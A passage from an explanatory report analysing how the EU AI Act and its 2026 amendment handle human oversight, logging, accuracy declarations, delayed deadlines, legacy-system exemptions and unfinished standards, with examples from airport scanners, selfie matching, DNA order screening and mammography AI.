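Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, but it sets no minimum. In the instructions for use, the provider must declare the system's accuracy and how it was measured. Because the Act defines an AI system as machine-based, the declared accuracy describes the machine without its reviewers, like the certification result for the CTX-5000. In the invented airport record, the provider could declare a detection rate of 93% even though the software and officers together stopped only 84% of weapons.

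High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and providers and deployers must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the matched input and the database searched. For other systems, it doesn't expressly require a log of overrides, so a deployer may be unable to tell how often reviewers corrected the AI.

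Under Article 9, providers must test a system before selling it, using measures and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance. This makes it harder to pick a flattering pass mark after seeing the results. Annex IV sets out what the technical file must contain:

- how the software components feed into one another
- an assessment of the human oversight measures needed
- the test methods, data and measures used
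- test logs, and all test reports dated and signed by the people responsible

The provider must keep this file for ten years. It covers far more than NIST's documentation draft, but it is for authorities and outside assessors, so buyers and the public may never see the test reports. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that the system may pose more risk to health, safety or fundamental rights than is reasonable and acceptable. An override needs information, competence, authority and time. The information comes mainly from the provider, while the Act explicitly makes the deployer responsible for competence and authority.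 The Act doesn't mention time, although "necessary support" could reasonably include it. A hospital that gave a qualified radiologist ten seconds per mammogram could argue that it had complied, because Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

The amendment weakened a separate duty to make staff knowledgeable about AI. As Legal 500 explains, companies must now help staff learn about AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

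### Which screening systems the Act covers

| System | Place in the Act | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Airport scanner | Annex I, Section B (aviation security) | Not directly |
| Selfie-to-document match | Excluded from the listed biometric uses | Usually not |
| DNA order screen | In neither annex | No |
| Mammography AI | Annex I, Section A (medical devices) | Yes, from August 2, 2028 |

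**Airport scanners** come under the EU's regulation on civil aviation security. Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to products in this part of Annex I. Instead, the Commission must take Articles 8 to 15 into account when it adopts detailed rules for approving and using security equipment that contains AI. This obligation has applied since July 27, 2026. It covers human oversight and accuracy but not Article 26, so any rules on officers' competence have to come from aviation law.

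The amendment also lets EU countries allow real-world tests that check these systems against the same articles. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which explain the amendment's aims, aviation and similar laws are expected to adopt matching requirements "in due course", but no date is given for aviation security. A country that allowed such tests could find out before then how officers perform with the software, if the trial included them.

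**Selfie matching** is a form of biometric verification, a one-to-one check that people are who they claim to be. Annex III excludes systems whose sole purpose is this check. A bank that also searched selfies against a gallery of known fraudsters could not rely on the exclusion, but its system might still not count as *remote* identification, because the user actively takes the selfie. A public benefits office is a harder case, because Annex III lists systems that evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. A provider could argue that checking identity differs from evaluating eligibility.

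The exclusion is easier to justify on privacy grounds than on reliability grounds. Checking a claimed identity is less intrusive than searching for a face in a crowd, but it can still shut people out of services. DHS estimated that about one in four legitimate users fail the full remote identity process. Where the exclusion applies, Article 14 does not require that a person be able to reverse those failures, although EU data protection law still applies.

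Neither annex lists DNA screening or checks on the customers who order DNA. The Commission can't easily add them, because it may add new uses to Annex III only within the eight areas already listed, such as education, employment and law enforcement, and none of these clearly fits a company deciding whether to make a DNA molecule. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, would probably have to add a new area. The Commission must report by August 2, 2028, on whether the list needs one. Other EU laws could still regulate DNA orders, but the AI Act's oversight duties don't currently protect against a language model mistakenly approving an impostor.

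**Mammography AI** is the only one of the four to which Article 14 will apply directly. Software that helps doctors diagnose cancer normally needs an outside assessment under the medical device regulation, and this requirement makes it high-risk under the AI Act. The assessor, called a notified body, can demand further tests or carry out its own. But the Commission may limit some of the Act's duties, including those in Article 14 but not those in Article 26, where medical device law offers equal or better protection. It must specify these limits by August 2, 2027. A hospital's duty under Article 26 to appoint competent overseers is therefore more secure than the software company's duty under Article 14 to make oversight possible.

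### The new dates and the exemption

The high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the date is now December 2, 2027. For regulated products, the date moved from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

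This argument is strong when applied to human oversight. Germany's standards institute published the draft oversight standard on August 7, 2026, five days after the duty would have taken effect for the listed uses. Companies would have had to interpret "effectively overseen" without even a draft standard. But standards are only one way to comply, and providers had known the text of Article 14 since 2024. The delay also leaves people screened before the new dates without the protection these duties would have given them.

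Critics who think the Act is too strict were also unhappy. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo thinks the real problem is overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. A delay does not resolve that disagreement, and it helps companies only if the missing standards are ready before the new dates.

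The exemption for existing systems may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one unit of a mammography system before August 2, 2028, can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed, and this deadline may apply to software for publicly run screening programmes.

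The exemption is defensible because hospitals can keep using equipment they have already bought and tested, and medical device law still applies to it. But it also gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes. Legal 500 warns businesses considering an early launch that a later redesign would bring the system under the Act. Transpara's move from version 1.7 to 2.1, which involved a new architecture and new training data, would probably count as a significant change. A company in that position could avoid the new duties by continuing to sell the older version, even if the newer one were more accurate.

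### The unfinished standards

The Act is worded generally and leaves the technical details to standards. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for standards in ten areas, including human oversight, logging and accuracy. Using the standards is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal refers to a standard, a system that meets it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise.

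Work on the standards is well behind schedule. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed it up, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first standard, on quality management, was adopted in July 2026 and has been in force since October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

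The logging standard, part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out for comment on May 28, 2026, more than 15 months after the due date for that stage. CEN plans to publish the final version on May 30, 2027. That would leave about six months before the first high-risk duties apply, and the Commission would still have to review the standard before citing it in the Official Journal. The amended Act sets fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again. The Commission can write its own specifications if the standards organisations miss their deadline.

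The logging draft would improve on the Act by requiring providers of systems that could cause irreversible harm to ensure that logs last until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. In breast screening, a missed cancer may take two years to come to light, so the Act's six-month minimum could let a hospital delete the logs long before anyone knew of the error.

The planned scope of the oversight standard narrowed during 2026. In March, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project entry from Serbia's standards institute, described part 3 as covering both transparency and human oversight. Transparency is now a separate part 2, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German institute's entry, lists part 3 as a draft on human oversight alone, open for comment until October 7, 2026.

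### The structure and process of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the architecture of effective oversight from its process. The architecture consists of the people, tools, responsibilities and organisation. The process is how information reaches the overseers and how their interventions reach the system. An airport supervisor with training and full authority to stop a scanner would be of little use if test results arrived three months late. Inspectors can check much of the architecture from documents, but to check the process they have to follow real or seeded cases through it.

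The architecture has a task layer and an oversight layer. In one example, an AI looks for bleeding on head scans. The task layer includes the AI and the doctors who review its flags. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and safety officers who watch for declining performance. The San Francisco baggage operators would belong to the task layer because they judged one alarm at a time.

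Gaube and colleagues divide oversight further by what it can change. Real-time oversight corrects individual outputs. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and can lead to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. The failures of the Epic Sepsis Model needed systemic oversight.

The line between using a system and overseeing it isn't always clear. One of the paper's examples of real-time oversight is a radiologist correcting an AI-written report, but that radiologist could equally be an ordinary user. This matters for Article 26 because a hospital could name its usual mammogram readers as its overseers and have nobody responsible for checking how the readers and the software perform together.

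The paper also describes three increasingly demanding kinds of effective oversight. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person recognises bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either alone. But a pair can achieve synergy and still be poor at detecting errors, as people helped by Gemini were in Shi and colleagues' experiment. An organisation that reported only the pair's overall accuracy would miss this weakness.

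Gaube and colleagues define the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This standard is more demanding than giving someone the means to intervene. They also warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control.

### Does anyone have to prove that overrides work?

One objection to Article 14 is that its five duties cover what a system must let people do, such as override it, without requiring proof that they do it well. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must correct and no time limit for correcting them. For most uses in Annex III, the provider also assesses its own compliance, with no outside examiner.

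Other articles fill some of the gap, so the objection is partly wrong. Article 9 requires testing to ensure that a system complies with all the high-risk requirements, including Article 14's rule that people must be able to oversee it "effectively". The provider must define the metrics and thresholds beforehand, and Annex IV requires signed test reports. Together, these provisions support a strong argument that a provider must test oversight.

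But they don't specify what kind of test. A provider could run a component test of the override button, showing that it worked in 1,000 out of 1,000 attempts and that every reviewer could find it. That test wouldn't measure whether reviewers press the button when the AI is wrong, which is the step that failed in the experiments on automation bias.

A good standard could close this gap by requiring providers to plant known AI errors among ordinary cases, then measure how many of these errors reviewers correct in time and how many correct outputs they overturn. With 200 planted errors and a correction rate of 60%, the measured rate would be accurate to within about seven percentage points if the decisions were independent, which is precise enough to reveal seriously weak oversight. The standard could leave the pass mark to each field, since wrongly clearing a bomb and needlessly taking a second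 look at a mammogram have very different consequences.

Even a good standard would not easily reach deployers. According to ISS, the planned oversight standard is mainly for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service. A software company can test its product with well-rested reviewers and plenty of time, but a hospital may use it with fewer staff and longer lists. The provider can't control those conditions, and Article 26 doesn't expressly require the hospital to repeat the test. A standard could help by requiring providers to include a set of planted cases with the product, so that each hospital could measure its own reviewers.

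A weak standard could be worse than none. If it required only a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, a provider that followed it would be presumed to comply, and an authority would have to prove that the oversight was inadequate. For remote biometric identification, standards also affect who assesses the system. An outside body must assess it if there is no standard or equivalent specification from the Commission, but a provider that fully applies a published standard may choose to do the assessment itself.
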